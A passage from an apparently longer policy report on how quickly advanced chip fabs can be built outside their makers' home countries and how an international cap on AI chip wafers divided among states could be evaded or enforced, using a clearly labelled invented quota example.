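In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to limit AI chip exports by destination. Eighteen allies, including Taiwan, Japan and Britain, could import freely, while most other countries could each receive the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027, with more for companies that met security conditions. A data centre in an allied country qualified for free access only if its owner and the owner's ultimate parent also had their headquarters in an allied country, so a company from elsewhere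 could not escape the limits by building there. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it kept the idea of checking headquarters. Under its January 2026 rule on AI chip exports, according to the law firm Pillsbury, a buyer loses the chance of a case-by-case review if its parent company is based in a country under an American arms embargo, even if the buyer itself is not.

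The newest American chip tariff does not depend on where a chip was made either. Since 15 January 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection has collected 25 percent on chips whose computing performance and memory speed fall within either of two narrow bands, one of which covers Nvidia's H200. Chips for American data centres are exempt. The government was due to review that exemption by 1 July but had published nothing by late August, as Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

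The president's proclamation (available on govinfo) describes a second phase with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. In September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay tariffs and that those not building there should expect them (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). On that basis, two identical chips from the same Taiwanese fab could face different tariffs because only one of the sellers also had a factory in the United States.

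## Chip factories built outside their makers' home countries since 2020

Desh Garments' plant cost $1.3 million and began sewing shirts 21 months after the company signed its contract with Daewoo. Chipmakers opening fabs abroad since 2020 have typically needed three to five years and billions of dollars, usually with help from the host government.

A chipmaker needs many more things than a garment firm does. It needs a site with permits, water and very steady power, and a cleanroom, which is a hall with almost no dust in the air. It fills the cleanroom with machines from a handful of suppliers, including ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines for advanced chips. Engineers then transfer the process, a recipe of a thousand or more steps, from a fab where it already works. Trained staff have to run it until the yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, is high enough for the fab to be profitable.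 AI accelerators then go through advanced packaging.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a number of nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. Nvidia's H100 is made with a 4-nanometre process, so a factory for AI accelerators has to use a process close to the newest.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2020 for its first advanced fab in the United States. It planned to spend $12 billion and process 20,000 wafers a month from 2024. Construction began in 2021. Permits seem to have caused little delay for the later buildings. TSMC started work on its third fab in April 2025 within hours of receiving the permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

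The first machines arrived in December 2022. TSMC listed the suppliers as Applied Materials, ASM, ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. In July 2023, TSMC postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. It began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, four and a half years after announcing the factory.

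TSMC also sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan, many of them for a year or more, much as Daewoo trained Desh's workers in Korea. It expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ 6,000 people. The City of Phoenix described the first fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan, in a promotional announcement that gives no figures, but Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reported in July 2026 that the fab was contributing to profits (Monica Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

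| Arizona fab | Construction began | Machines arrive | Volume production | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 | 4 nm |
| Second | 2022 | Late 2026 | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 | 3 nm |
| Third | April 2025 | Planned for September 2027 | Planned by the end of the decade | 2 nm and A16, the generation after it |
| Fifth | 4 December 2026 | No public date | No public date | Not announced |

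The second fab was originally due in 2026 (TSMC 2022, *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona*), but TSMC later moved the date to 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 it brought production forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*). By October it was aiming for the third quarter of 2027 (张, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call). The building was complete in 2025, about a year before the machines went in. If the plan holds, the second fab will take about half as long as the first to go from first machines to volume production, probably because TSMC now has trained staff and suppliers nearby.

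Packaging in Arizona lags behind the fabs. TSMC began early construction work on its first advanced packaging plant there only in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that two such plants may open by 2028. Until then, processors made in Phoenix have to go elsewhere, usually to Taiwan, for packaging into finished accelerators.

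TSMC's planned investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. President Trump put it at $365 billion when the company broke ground on the fifth fab, but TSMC told Reuters that the official figure had not changed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the total, an average of about $22 billion each. In 2024 the US government awarded TSMC a grant of $6.6 billion for the first three fabs, about a tenth of their expected cost of $65 billion. It also gives chipmakers a tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25 to 35 percent of eligible investment.

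### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC and Sony announced TSMC's first Japanese fab in November 2021. Construction began in April 2022 and production started in December 2024, as TSMC had agreed with Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

METI's official summary of the project, *特定半導体生産施設整備等計画の概要* (2022), helps explain the project's speed. The fab would make chips on 12 to 28 nanometre processes, which TSMC had used for years and which do not need extreme ultraviolet light. Of the planned 1,700 staff, 300 would come from Taiwan and 200 from Sony, which already had a chip plant in the area, leaving 1,200 to hire locally. The fab would cost about $8.6 billion and process 55,000 wafers a month, and the government agreed to pay up to ¥476 billion.

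A fab like this cannot make modern AI accelerators, but it suits the sensors and car electronics of its Japanese part-owners, Sony and the car parts maker Denso. In October 2026 METI approved a smaller plan for it, 45,000 wafers a month, all on the older 22- and 28-nanometre processes.

When METI approved TSMC's second Kumamoto fab in February 2024, the plan was to process 48,000 wafers a month on advanced lines of 6 to 12 nanometres, with the first shipments in late 2027. METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025) gives the cost as $13.9 billion, including some older lines that did not qualify for support, and the maximum subsidy as ¥732 billion. Construction began only in October 2025. At a press conference published by METI, a reporter told the minister that by December so few heavy machines remained on the site that residents feared work had stopped. The minister did not explain the change, but news reports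 suggested that TSMC was considering a newer process.

In February 2026 TSMC announced that the fab would make 3-nanometre chips to meet demand for AI. TrendForce reported that the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun put the new cost at $17 billion, up from $12.2 billion for the lines in the old plan that qualified for support. Taiwan's economic ministry approved the change on 31 March. A magnitude 7 earthquake struck Kumamoto in July. Work on the second fab had resumed by the next day, while engineers at the first were still checking and recalibrating their machines, according to Joseph Chen's Digitimes report *TSMC* (2026). Japan approved the new plan on 16 October, with production due to start in December 2028, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026).

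The new plan is for far fewer wafers. Taiwan approved 15,000 a month (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). Japan has approved only a first phase of 6,000. TSMC may add more later, depending on how much the Japanese government pays.

| Plan | Process | Estimated cost | Wafers a month | Cost for each wafer of monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
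| Kumamoto, first fab | 12–28 nm | $8.6 billion | 55,000 | $156,000 |
| Kumamoto, second fab, 2024 plan | 6–12 nm | $12.2 billion | 48,000 | $254,000 |
| Arizona, first fab, 2020 plan | 5 nm | $12 billion | 20,000 | $600,000 |
| Kumamoto, second fab, 2026 plan | 3 nm | $17 billion | 15,000 | $1.1 million |

These figures are rough because they come from plans, and the last row combines a newspaper's cost estimate with the capacity that Taiwan approved. Still, capacity costs about seven times as much in the last row as in the first, so the first Kumamoto fab is a poor guide to how quickly or cheaply a company could make AI chips in a new country.

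### Samsung in Texas and TSMC in Dresden

Samsung had made chips in Austin, Texas, since the 1990s when it announced a $17 billion fab in nearby Taylor in November 2021. It planned to start production in the second half of 2024, but it struggled to find customers and postponed the project. Tesla then placed a $16.5 billion order in July 2025. A fab abroad can therefore stand idle for lack of orders even when its owner has the technology and a local workforce.

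TSMC's Dresden fab is a joint venture with the European chip companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP. TSMC announced it in August 2023 and planned to begin production by the end of 2027. It is to produce 40,000 wafers a month on 12- to 28-nanometre processes. It will cost more than €10 billion, of which Germany is paying about €5 billion. Construction was under way in October 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Like the first Kumamoto fab, it will make chips mainly for cars and industrial machines.

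### Who can stop a move

A few governments and companies can block or delay an advanced chip factory almost anywhere, whereas no exporting country under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement could have prevented its rivals from buying sewing machines.

Taiwan's government decides which processes TSMC may use abroad. Its economic ministry authorised $5.26 billion for the second Kumamoto fab in June 2024, when the plan was for 6- to 12-nanometre chips, and had to approve the project again when TSMC changed the process. In May 2025 the government was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes and on chip investment abroad, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). That November, officials said they intended to let TSMC use a process abroad only if it had already introduced two newer generations in Taiwan.

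A rule that kept fabs abroad two generations behind would slow AI chip production there without preventing it. TSMC is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in Kumamoto in December 2028, the same year it plans to have its A14 process, two generations ahead, in volume production in Taiwan. AI accelerators do not use the newest process. Nvidia was still selling 4-nanometre accelerators when TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. Fabs abroad might therefore be only a few years behind on accelerators.

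Taiwan may also relax the rule under pressure. The United States agreed a trade and investment deal with Taiwan in January 2026, and the Commerce Department credits that deal with TSMC's additional $100 billion for Arizona. A smaller country with spare quota would have much less to offer Taiwan or threaten it with.

The Netherlands and the United States control exports of chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Since October 2022 American rules have also restricted American companies and engineers from servicing advanced fabs there. The restrictions affect fabs that are already open, because their machines need constant maintenance and spare parts. Even foreign-owned fabs in China need American permission to bring in American equipment. In 2025 the US government withdrew the standing authorisations that had let TSMC, Samsung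 and SK Hynix do this, and then replaced them with yearly licences.

An international agreement on AI chips would probably strengthen these controls. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which governments would, by default, block chipmaking machines from going to places outside the agreement. They suggest tracking the machines as well as the chips. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or political resistance.

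ASML also makes a limited number of machines. It sold 44 extreme ultraviolet machines in 2024, and TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron all want them. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month and exposes each one to extreme ultraviolet light 20 times, for a total of 400,000 exposures. If one machine can make 2,000 exposures a day, or 60,000 a month, the fab needs seven machines. The machines sold in 2024 would then have equipped about six such fabs.

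On the same assumptions, the first phase at Kumamoto needs only two machines. ASML's output therefore limits the whole industry's growth more than it prevents a company from opening one small fab in a new country. But a company that sends machines to a new fab cannot use them to expand an old one, and it cannot easily move the machines it already has. The owner of a garment plant in South Africa could call his factory a caravan, but an extreme ultraviolet machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in some 40 containers and takes engineers months to install.

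TSMC can also refuse. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed talks with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, about using its capacity. Wei was open to various arrangements but insisted that TSMC operate the factory. TSMC had nearly 25 projects under way worldwide. It planned 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad, so a government hoping to attract one would be competing for a small share of the company's engineers.

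### Quicker routes

A chipmaker can save time by expanding a foreign site that already has staff, suppliers and permits. Micron, an American company, has made memory chips in Hiroshima since it took over the Japanese firm Elpida in 2013. Japan's industry ministry, METI, has approved three rounds of investment there, each for 40,000 wafers a month.

| METI approval for Micron in Hiroshima | Planned first shipment | Time between them | Cost | Maximum subsidy |
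|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | June to August 2023 | 9–11 months | ¥139 billion | ¥46 billion |
| October 2023, with extreme ultraviolet machines | December 2025 to February 2026 | 26–28 months | ¥500 billion | ¥167 billion |
| September 2025 | June to August 2028 | 33–35 months | ¥1.5 trillion | ¥500 billion |

Micron may have started some of the work before approval, so the projects probably took longer than these intervals. The two later intervals are similar to the 29 months that TSMC expects between breaking ground on its third Arizona fab and moving in the machines. A large expansion takes at least two to three years, even at an established site.

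An existing fab can switch products much faster if the new chip uses the same process. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that TSMC had begun making its Blackwell AI processors in Phoenix, months after the fab opened, and the two companies showed the first finished wafer in October. A customer still has to check that its chip works on the new line, and wafers take several months to process. But a 4-nanometre fab abroad that makes phone chips could probably switch to AI processors within a year. The switch would displace other customers. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026.

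Switching to a newer process takes longer. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026), but it has not published how long this takes. The conversion is possible partly because the two processes share many machines. A fab built for 28-nanometre chips lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines and much else, so converting it would be close to building a new one. Changing plans before a fab is finished can also delay production. TSMC expects to start production at its second Kumamoto fab 34 months after it announced the change and about a year later than originally planned.

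A local company can also license a process and run the fab itself, as the Japanese company Rapidus is doing with technology from IBM. Rapidus began in 2022, and that December the two companies agreed to develop IBM's 2-nanometre process for mass production. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research centre in Albany, New York, and they began returning in November 2024 to start a pilot line in Hokkaido, in northern Japan. In July 2025 Rapidus announced that it had made working transistors there. It plans to begin mass production in 2027, about five years after the agreement.

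This is no faster than TSMC's first move to Arizona, and it is less certain. Daewoo taught Desh a method it used every day in its own factories, whereas IBM had only developed the 2-nanometre process in a laboratory and no longer made chips in volume. Rapidus has to raise the yield on its own and find customers. The Japanese government had provided ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026 (TechNews, *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資*, 2026) and plans to invest another ¥400 billion by fiscal 2029 (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus*, 2026). Private companies have been more cautious, though they invested ¥168 billion in February 2026, in a round where the government invested ¥100 billion (METI, *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会*, 2026).

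| Route | Best example | Time to volume production | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chip on a process the fab already runs | Nvidia's processors in Arizona | Probably under a year | Done |
| Expansion of an existing site abroad | Micron in Hiroshima | About 1 to 3 years | Partly planned |
| New fab with an older process | TSMC's first Kumamoto fab | 3 years | Done |
| New fab with an advanced process | TSMC's first Arizona fab | 4½ years | Done |
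| Licence to a local firm | Rapidus and IBM | About 5 years | Planned |

### What subsidies can buy

Governments now pay for chip factories in places that had none of that kind. Subsidies can offset the cost of building there, but money alone may not be enough to attract a factory. Japan's ¥2.17 trillion chip fund can cover up to half the cost of a qualifying project, according to NEDO's *特定半導体基金事業*. Under a tariff agreement, Japan is also helping to fund a chip plant in the United States (Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026)).

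TSMC could probably afford to build abroad with much less help. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later, according to a transcript on AllMind. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A garment firm that earned a few cents on each shirt had to consider every difference in wages and freight, but a company with TSMC's margins can accept a more expensive location if it has another reason to go there.

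But almost all the money has gone to countries that already had a chip industry. Sony already had a plant and engineers in Kumamoto. METI's *特定半導体生産施設整備等計画の概要* (2024), which sets out TSMC's plan for the second fab, praises Japan's machine and material suppliers, skilled workers and quick decisions. Intel had made chips near Phoenix for decades, and Dresden has had chip plants since East German times. Even Rapidus, which built in a region with little chipmaking, could recruit experienced engineers from the rest of Japan.

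India has gone furthest in subsidising a fab where there was no commercial chip-making industry. In February 2024 its government agreed to pay half the cost of a fab in the state of Gujarat, which the Indian conglomerate Tata would build with technology from the Taiwanese company PSMC. The fab is to make chips at 28 nanometres and above, so even if it succeeds, its technology will be several generations behind what AI accelerators require.

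Subsidies also tie a fab to its location. In return for the subsidy, METI required TSMC's first Kumamoto fab to plan for at least ten years of continuous production and to raise output when chips were scarce. Garment makers in Lesotho and Namibia could leave when the quotas ended, but a chipmaker that takes public money commits itself for a decade or more and would want assurance that its quota would last as long.

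### Which states could take an advanced fab

A company could hardly build a new fab from bare ground within two years, so in that time it could expand AI chip production only by switching lines at a working fab with a suitable process or by installing machines in a finished building. The states with such facilities are mainly Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Ireland also qualifies for Intel's own chips, since Intel has run extreme ultraviolet machines at Leixlip since 2023.

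Japan, Germany, Singapore and perhaps a few other countries could have a new advanced fab within about five years. They have chip engineers, dependable power and water, money for subsidies, and good relations with Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. They would also need a company such as TSMC that is willing to build there. The first test of this estimate will be in Japan, where TSMC's 3-nanometre fab and Rapidus are both due to start production before the end of 2028. A delay of a year is quite possible, judging by TSMC's record in Arizona.

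Over ten years, more states might be able to host advanced chipmaking, but the evidence is much thinner. A large or rich state with little chipmaking today, such as India or Saudi Arabia, might first build a fab for older chips, train a workforce there, and then bring in a more advanced process. No state has completed this sequence since 2020, so the ten-year forecast is an extrapolation. It also assumes that the governments controlling the machines and the process would agree, and they might refuse a country close to China.

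Poor countries like those that attracted garment factories have almost no chance of getting an advanced fab in that time. Desh needed about 130 people with eight months' training, but a new fab needs a thousand or more skilled people at the start, and suppliers who can repair its machines at short notice.

Packaging could spread more easily than chip fabrication. TSMC's first packaging plants in Arizona may take about two years to build, and countries such as Malaysia already have large assembly and testing industries. A country with no prospect of an advanced fab might therefore still finish accelerators from processors and memory made elsewhere. The origin rule would determine whether those accelerators counted against its quota.

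## A cap on AI wafers divided among states, worked through

No government has set quotas for AI chips, so the quotas, outputs and fabs in this example are invented. Suppose five governments agree to cap the number of wafers processed into AI processors at 1,200,000 a year and divide this total among themselves. Taiwan and the United States already use their full quotas, Korea and Japan use only part of theirs, and a fifth state, the newcomer, has a quota but no fab.

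| State | Quota, wafers a year | Output, wafers a year | Spare quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Korea | 160,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| United States | 140,000 | 140,000 | 0 |
| Japan | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Newcomer | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 1,080,000 | 120,000 |

China is missing only to keep the example small. A real cap could hardly leave it out, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes it one of the council's two founding members.

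The cap covers only processor wafers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts processor wafers, packaging wafers and high-bandwidth memory separately in its *AI chip components documentation*, and a treaty would have to do the same. Suppose a processor wafer yields 60 processors, while a packaging wafer, which supplies the base under the finished chips, holds 30 accelerators with one processor each. A limit of 1,200,000 packaging wafers would allow half as many accelerators as the same limit on processor wafers. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 supply of packaging wafers at about 580,000 to 625,000, so the industry in this example is considerably larger than the real one was that year, but its proportions matter more than its size.

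### Firms fill the spare quota

A Taiwanese chipmaker with more orders than quota can have the extra wafers made in Korea, Japan or the newcomer state. This is quota hopping, and it breaks no rules. If firms use all 120,000 spare wafers, output rises by 11 percent, from 1,080,000 to 1,200,000, which is still within the cap.

The increase is a problem only if the governments chose 1,200,000 expecting some of it to go unused. They should judge the number as if firms will use all of it.

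Some states would take longer than others to fill their quotas. Korea could probably switch lines at its existing fabs to AI chips within about a year. The first phase of TSMC's planned 3-nanometre fab in Kumamoto would process 72,000 wafers a year, more than Japan's invented quota. The newcomer's quota of 40,000 wafers a year is about half the output of that first phase. No company would build an advanced fab for that quota alone, so the owner would have to fill the remaining capacity with phone processors or other chips outside the cap.

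### A fab in a state with no limit

In this case, world output again starts at 1,080,000 AI wafers a year. A company then opens a fab in a state that is not on the list and so has no quota, and makes 20,000 AI wafers a month there, or 240,000 a year. World output rises to 1,320,000, which is 10 percent over the cap, although all five listed states are within their quotas. If the listed states then fill their spare quota, the total reaches 1,440,000.

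The unlisted state need not be poor or remote, since Germany, Singapore and Ireland are all off the list. Germany and Singapore might each have an advanced fab within about five years, and Intel might be able to switch some of its Irish lines to AI processors without building anything.

The five governments would want to offer such a state a quota to bring it into the agreement. If they copy the base-period rule from the textile agreements, the quota cannot be lower than the state's recent output, so the state receives 240,000 wafers a year. Total permitted output rises to 1,440,000 wafers a year, 20 percent above the original cap. At the textile standard of 6 percent annual growth, the state's quota would rise to 254,400 wafers the following year.

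The newcomer joined at the start and got 40,000 wafers, while the state that stayed out and built a fab got six times as many, more than Korea or the United States. That would give other governments a reason to build fabs before signing.

The governments could keep the total at 1,200,000 by cutting every quota, including the new one, by a sixth. Taiwan's quota would fall to about 667,000, so its fabs would have to make 133,000 fewer AI wafers a year. The US quota would fall to about 117,000, and US fabs would have to make 23,000 fewer. Korea's quota would fall to about 133,000 and Japan's to 50,000, but both would still be above current output, so only the states that had used their whole quota would lose production.

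### Packaging in another state

Suppose instead that a chip's origin follows packaging, as it may under the European Union's current general test. Taiwanese fabs process 840,000 wafers and send the chips from 40,000 of them to the newcomer state for packaging. The official count is 800,000 wafers for Taiwan and 40,000 for the newcomer, which still has no fab.

Taiwan has processed 5 percent more wafers than its quota allows, but world output is 1,120,000, below the cap. Output could exceed the cap only if the packaging plant is in an unlisted state, because those 40,000 wafers would then count against no state's quota. If the five states also filled their quotas, actual output would be 1,240,000, and each additional packaging plant in an unlisted state could raise it further.

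### Shifted output and excess output

Let *x* be the number of AI wafers that the world's fabs process in a year and *Q* the cap. Excess output is *x* − *Q* when *x* exceeds *Q*. Shifted output is production that moves to another state, or counts against another state's quota, while *x* stays at or below *Q*.

| Change from the starting position | Wafers processed worldwide | Sum of all quotas | Result |
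|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080,000 | 1,200,000 | 120,000 below the cap |
| Firms fill the spare quota | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | Output has shifted or grown within the cap |
| A fab opens in an unlisted state | 1,320,000 | 1,200,000 | Excess of 120,000 |
| That state gets a base-period quota | 1,320,000, later up to 1,440,000 | 1,440,000 | Excess of 120,000, later up to 240,000, all of it now permitted |
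| The newcomer packages Taiwanese chips | 1,120,000 | 1,200,000 | 40,000 wafers counted in the wrong state, no excess |

Excess output is the main concern for anyone who wants a cap to slow AI. Governments that want fabs at home will also care about shifted output. Shifts can matter for safety too, because they spread the ability to make chips. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

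### One total, with zero for unlisted states

The governments could write the cap as a single world total and give every unlisted state a quota of zero. The new fab would then break the cap with its first AI wafer. The governments would also have to drop the base-period rule, so that any new quota would have to be taken from an existing one.

Legally, though, a treaty binds only the states that join it. Members can set an outsider's quota at zero to show what they will oppose, but they still need a way to enforce it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, suggests refusing outsiders chips and chipmaking machines, banning imports of their AI services and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. It also suggests offering them access to the members' computing clusters as an incentive to join, and helping poorer countries with the costs.

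The US government has considered a similar default for buying chips. It drafted a regulation that would have restricted AI chip exports to anywhere in the world without American approval, but withdrew it in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Members of the Secure Chips Agreement outlined in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would also not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to a state until it complied with international safeguards.

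A latecomer could earn access under the Secure Chips Agreement without taking anything from other states, but under a divided production cap it would have to persuade another state to give up wafers, which is much harder. Germany, Ireland and Singapore would have reason to object to that, as would India, which is subsidising its first commercial fab.

Compensation might soften the objection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less, as a model for limiting chip output. Governments could similarly pay latecomers not to build fabs. A state given no quota might also look for other partners. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Xi Jinping offered developing countries a Chinese-led network for open-source AI at the BRICS summit of large emerging economies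 in New Delhi in September 2026.

### Counting at wafer processing

If each wafer counts in the state whose fab processed it, packaging abroad no longer changes the count. Taiwan's 840,000 wafers all count against its quota, which puts it 40,000 over. This rule does not affect the fab in the unlisted state or the quota that the base-period rule gives it.

Inspectors would have to tell AI wafers from others made on the same lines. The Decoder reported that AI chips made up just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, a share that analysts expected to reach 86 percent. Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to distinguish because they have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. But manufacturers add the memory only during packaging, so inspectors at the fab would have to rely on the processor's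 design.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger for inspectors to check. The ledger could also help inspectors find the chips later. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres.

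The treaty would also have to say which step of wafer processing decides where a wafer is counted. According to The Decoder, TSMC has been moving some layers of its 3-nanometre work to other fabs to make more room. If the last layer decided the count, a Taiwanese company could do most of the work at home and finish 40,000 wafers in the newcomer state. Counting wafers where fabs form the transistors would prevent this, much as the European rule of 1989 used diffusion to decide a chip's origin.

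A cap on wafers does not cap computing power, even if every wafer is counted. Suppose a new process gets 30 percent more computing out of each wafer. The 1,200,000 wafers allowed under the cap would then provide as much computing as 1,560,000 wafers made with the old process, a bigger increase than the fab in the unlisted state caused. Governments could avoid this by capping computing power instead, but they would need to agree on how to measure it for every new chip.

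If wafers are counted where they are fabricated, the newcomer can't use its quota until it has a fab. Countries with large packaging industries, such as Malaysia, would probably object that their plants earned them no share of the cap. Taiwan could not use another state's quota without moving fabs there.

### Approving fabs and controlling machines

A joint body could require its approval for each new advanced fab in a member state. This would stop a member from building a fab first and then demanding a quota for it. Construction takes years, so inspectors would have plenty of warning. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the technology for spotting new fabs its highest readiness rating. It gives a rating one level lower to inspections that check whether a fab stays below a maximum output, because these would need significant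 work before anyone could use them.

A rule requiring approval of new fabs would not cover an existing fab that switched to AI chips, as Intel's fab in Ireland might. It would also miss packaging plants unless it included them, and it would have no legal force in a state outside the agreement.

Controlling machine sales does affect states outside the agreement. The fab in the unlisted state would need about seven extreme ultraviolet machines at 20 exposures a wafer. An older estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is that ten machines can handle about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, and at that rate the fab would need about 13. Seven to 13 machines would be 16 to 30 percent of the extreme ultraviolet machines ASML sold in 2024, so the company could not supply them unnoticed.

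Machine controls would not affect equipment already installed, or a state that makes its own machines. China is trying to replicate every step of the chip supply chain, though the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes its progress as slow.

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, transfers of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, but the Executive Council would judge each transfer of chipmaking machines by the risk that the receiving state might divert them or leave the agreement. The reasoning is that chips last a few years, while a fab can keep making them for much longer.

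The newcomer has joined the agreement and has a legitimate quota of 40,000 wafers, but either the United States or China could stop it from equipping a fab. The controls that stop excess output would also block a shift in production within the cap. TSMC might object as well, because it would need the council's approval to equip its fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto.

The draft also has a gap. It does not restrict members from sending each other machines for advanced chips other than AI chips, but the same extreme ultraviolet machines can make both phone and AI processors. A member could equip a fab for phone chips and later switch it to AI chips. The draft leaves the definitions to an annex. It also provides for monitoring of any plant that could produce AI chips, so inspectors might notice the switch, but the machines would already be there.

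*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* has a broader list of equipment to track, including chip design software, inspection tools, and the bonding machines used in advanced packaging. A company that made undeclared transfers of listed equipment could lose access to further supplies. If governments also refused packaging machines to unlisted states, they could keep chips from going there to escape the quotas.

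### Counting by parent company

Governments could instead count wafers against the state where the fab's owner has its headquarters. American export controls already take account of a chip buyer's parent company. According to a news summary, *Senators Urge Tightening of Rules on Chip Contract Manufacturers* (2026), the Commerce Department has clarified that sales to Chinese firms' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia need a licence, though experts still worried about front companies.

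Suppose Taiwanese companies own the fabs that make 100,000 of the 140,000 American wafers and all 20,000 of the Japanese ones. Taiwan's count rises from 800,000 to 920,000, which is 120,000 over its quota, and the American count falls to 40,000. No production has moved, and world output is still 1,080,000. The governments would have to redraw the quotas before they could use the rule.

Once the states counted each fab's output against the quota of its parent company's home state, a Taiwanese company could not get more quota by building abroad. It also could not use spare quota in other states, even though doing so would keep total production within the cap. The rule would stop the fab in the unlisted state only if its owner came from a listed state with no quota left. A local company could run the fab under a foreign licence, as Rapidus plans to do with IBM's process, and the output would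 not count against the quota of the licensor's home state. For joint ventures, such as TSMC's in Dresden, the states would need a rule on how large a stake makes a company the parent.

The governments would also have to decide whether the parent is the manufacturer or the designer. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. If the parent were the designer, most of the 1,080,000 wafers would count against the United States' quota of 140,000.

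Latecomers would lose their best chance of attracting a fab, since a foreign chipmaker would gain no quota by building there. The United States and Japan would probably object too, because both have offered TSMC billions of dollars to build fabs on their territory.

### What each remedy stops

| Remedy | Filling spare quota | Fab in an unlisted state | Base-period quota for that fab | Packaging in the newcomer state |
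|---|---|---|---|---|
| One total, zero for unlisted states | Allows it | Forbids it, but needs a way to enforce this on outsiders | Stops it if new quotas come out of the total | Allows it |
| Counting at wafer processing | Allows it | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| Approval of new fabs | Delays the newcomer | Stops it only if the state has accepted the rule and the fab is new | Same as for the fab | No effect |
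| Control of machine sales | Delays the newcomer and perhaps Japan | Stops it unless the state already has machines or makes its own | Same as for the fab | Stops it only if it covers packaging machines |
| Counting by parent company | Stops foreign firms, not local ones | Stops firms whose home quota is full | Stops it if the fab's foreign owner is charged | Stops it if the fab's owner is charged |

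Setting a single total and counting at the wafer-processing stage would together make any excess production a breach, at least on paper. Controlling machine sales is the strongest way to enforce that total against a state outside the agreement. Requiring approval for new fabs adds early warning, mainly about members. Counting by parent company would be the most disruptive and would mostly prevent shifts in production that don't change the total, so it seems the least useful of the five measures.

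### Monitoring and shares in the published drafts

The two published proposals with production caps already combine several of these remedies. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only these two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. Both would also have someone check output at the fab. The comparison classes this as production tracking, and it lists fab inspections as a separate measure in three other proposals.

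The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids most of the trouble in the invented case because it contains no state quotas. Monitoring begins at the fab, so it does not matter where chips are packaged. Any limit the council set on yearly output would leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth, while preventing a stockpile that a departing member could use. The draft has no rule for deciding which fabs would slow down if that limit fell below what they could make, so the states would probably bargain over shares.

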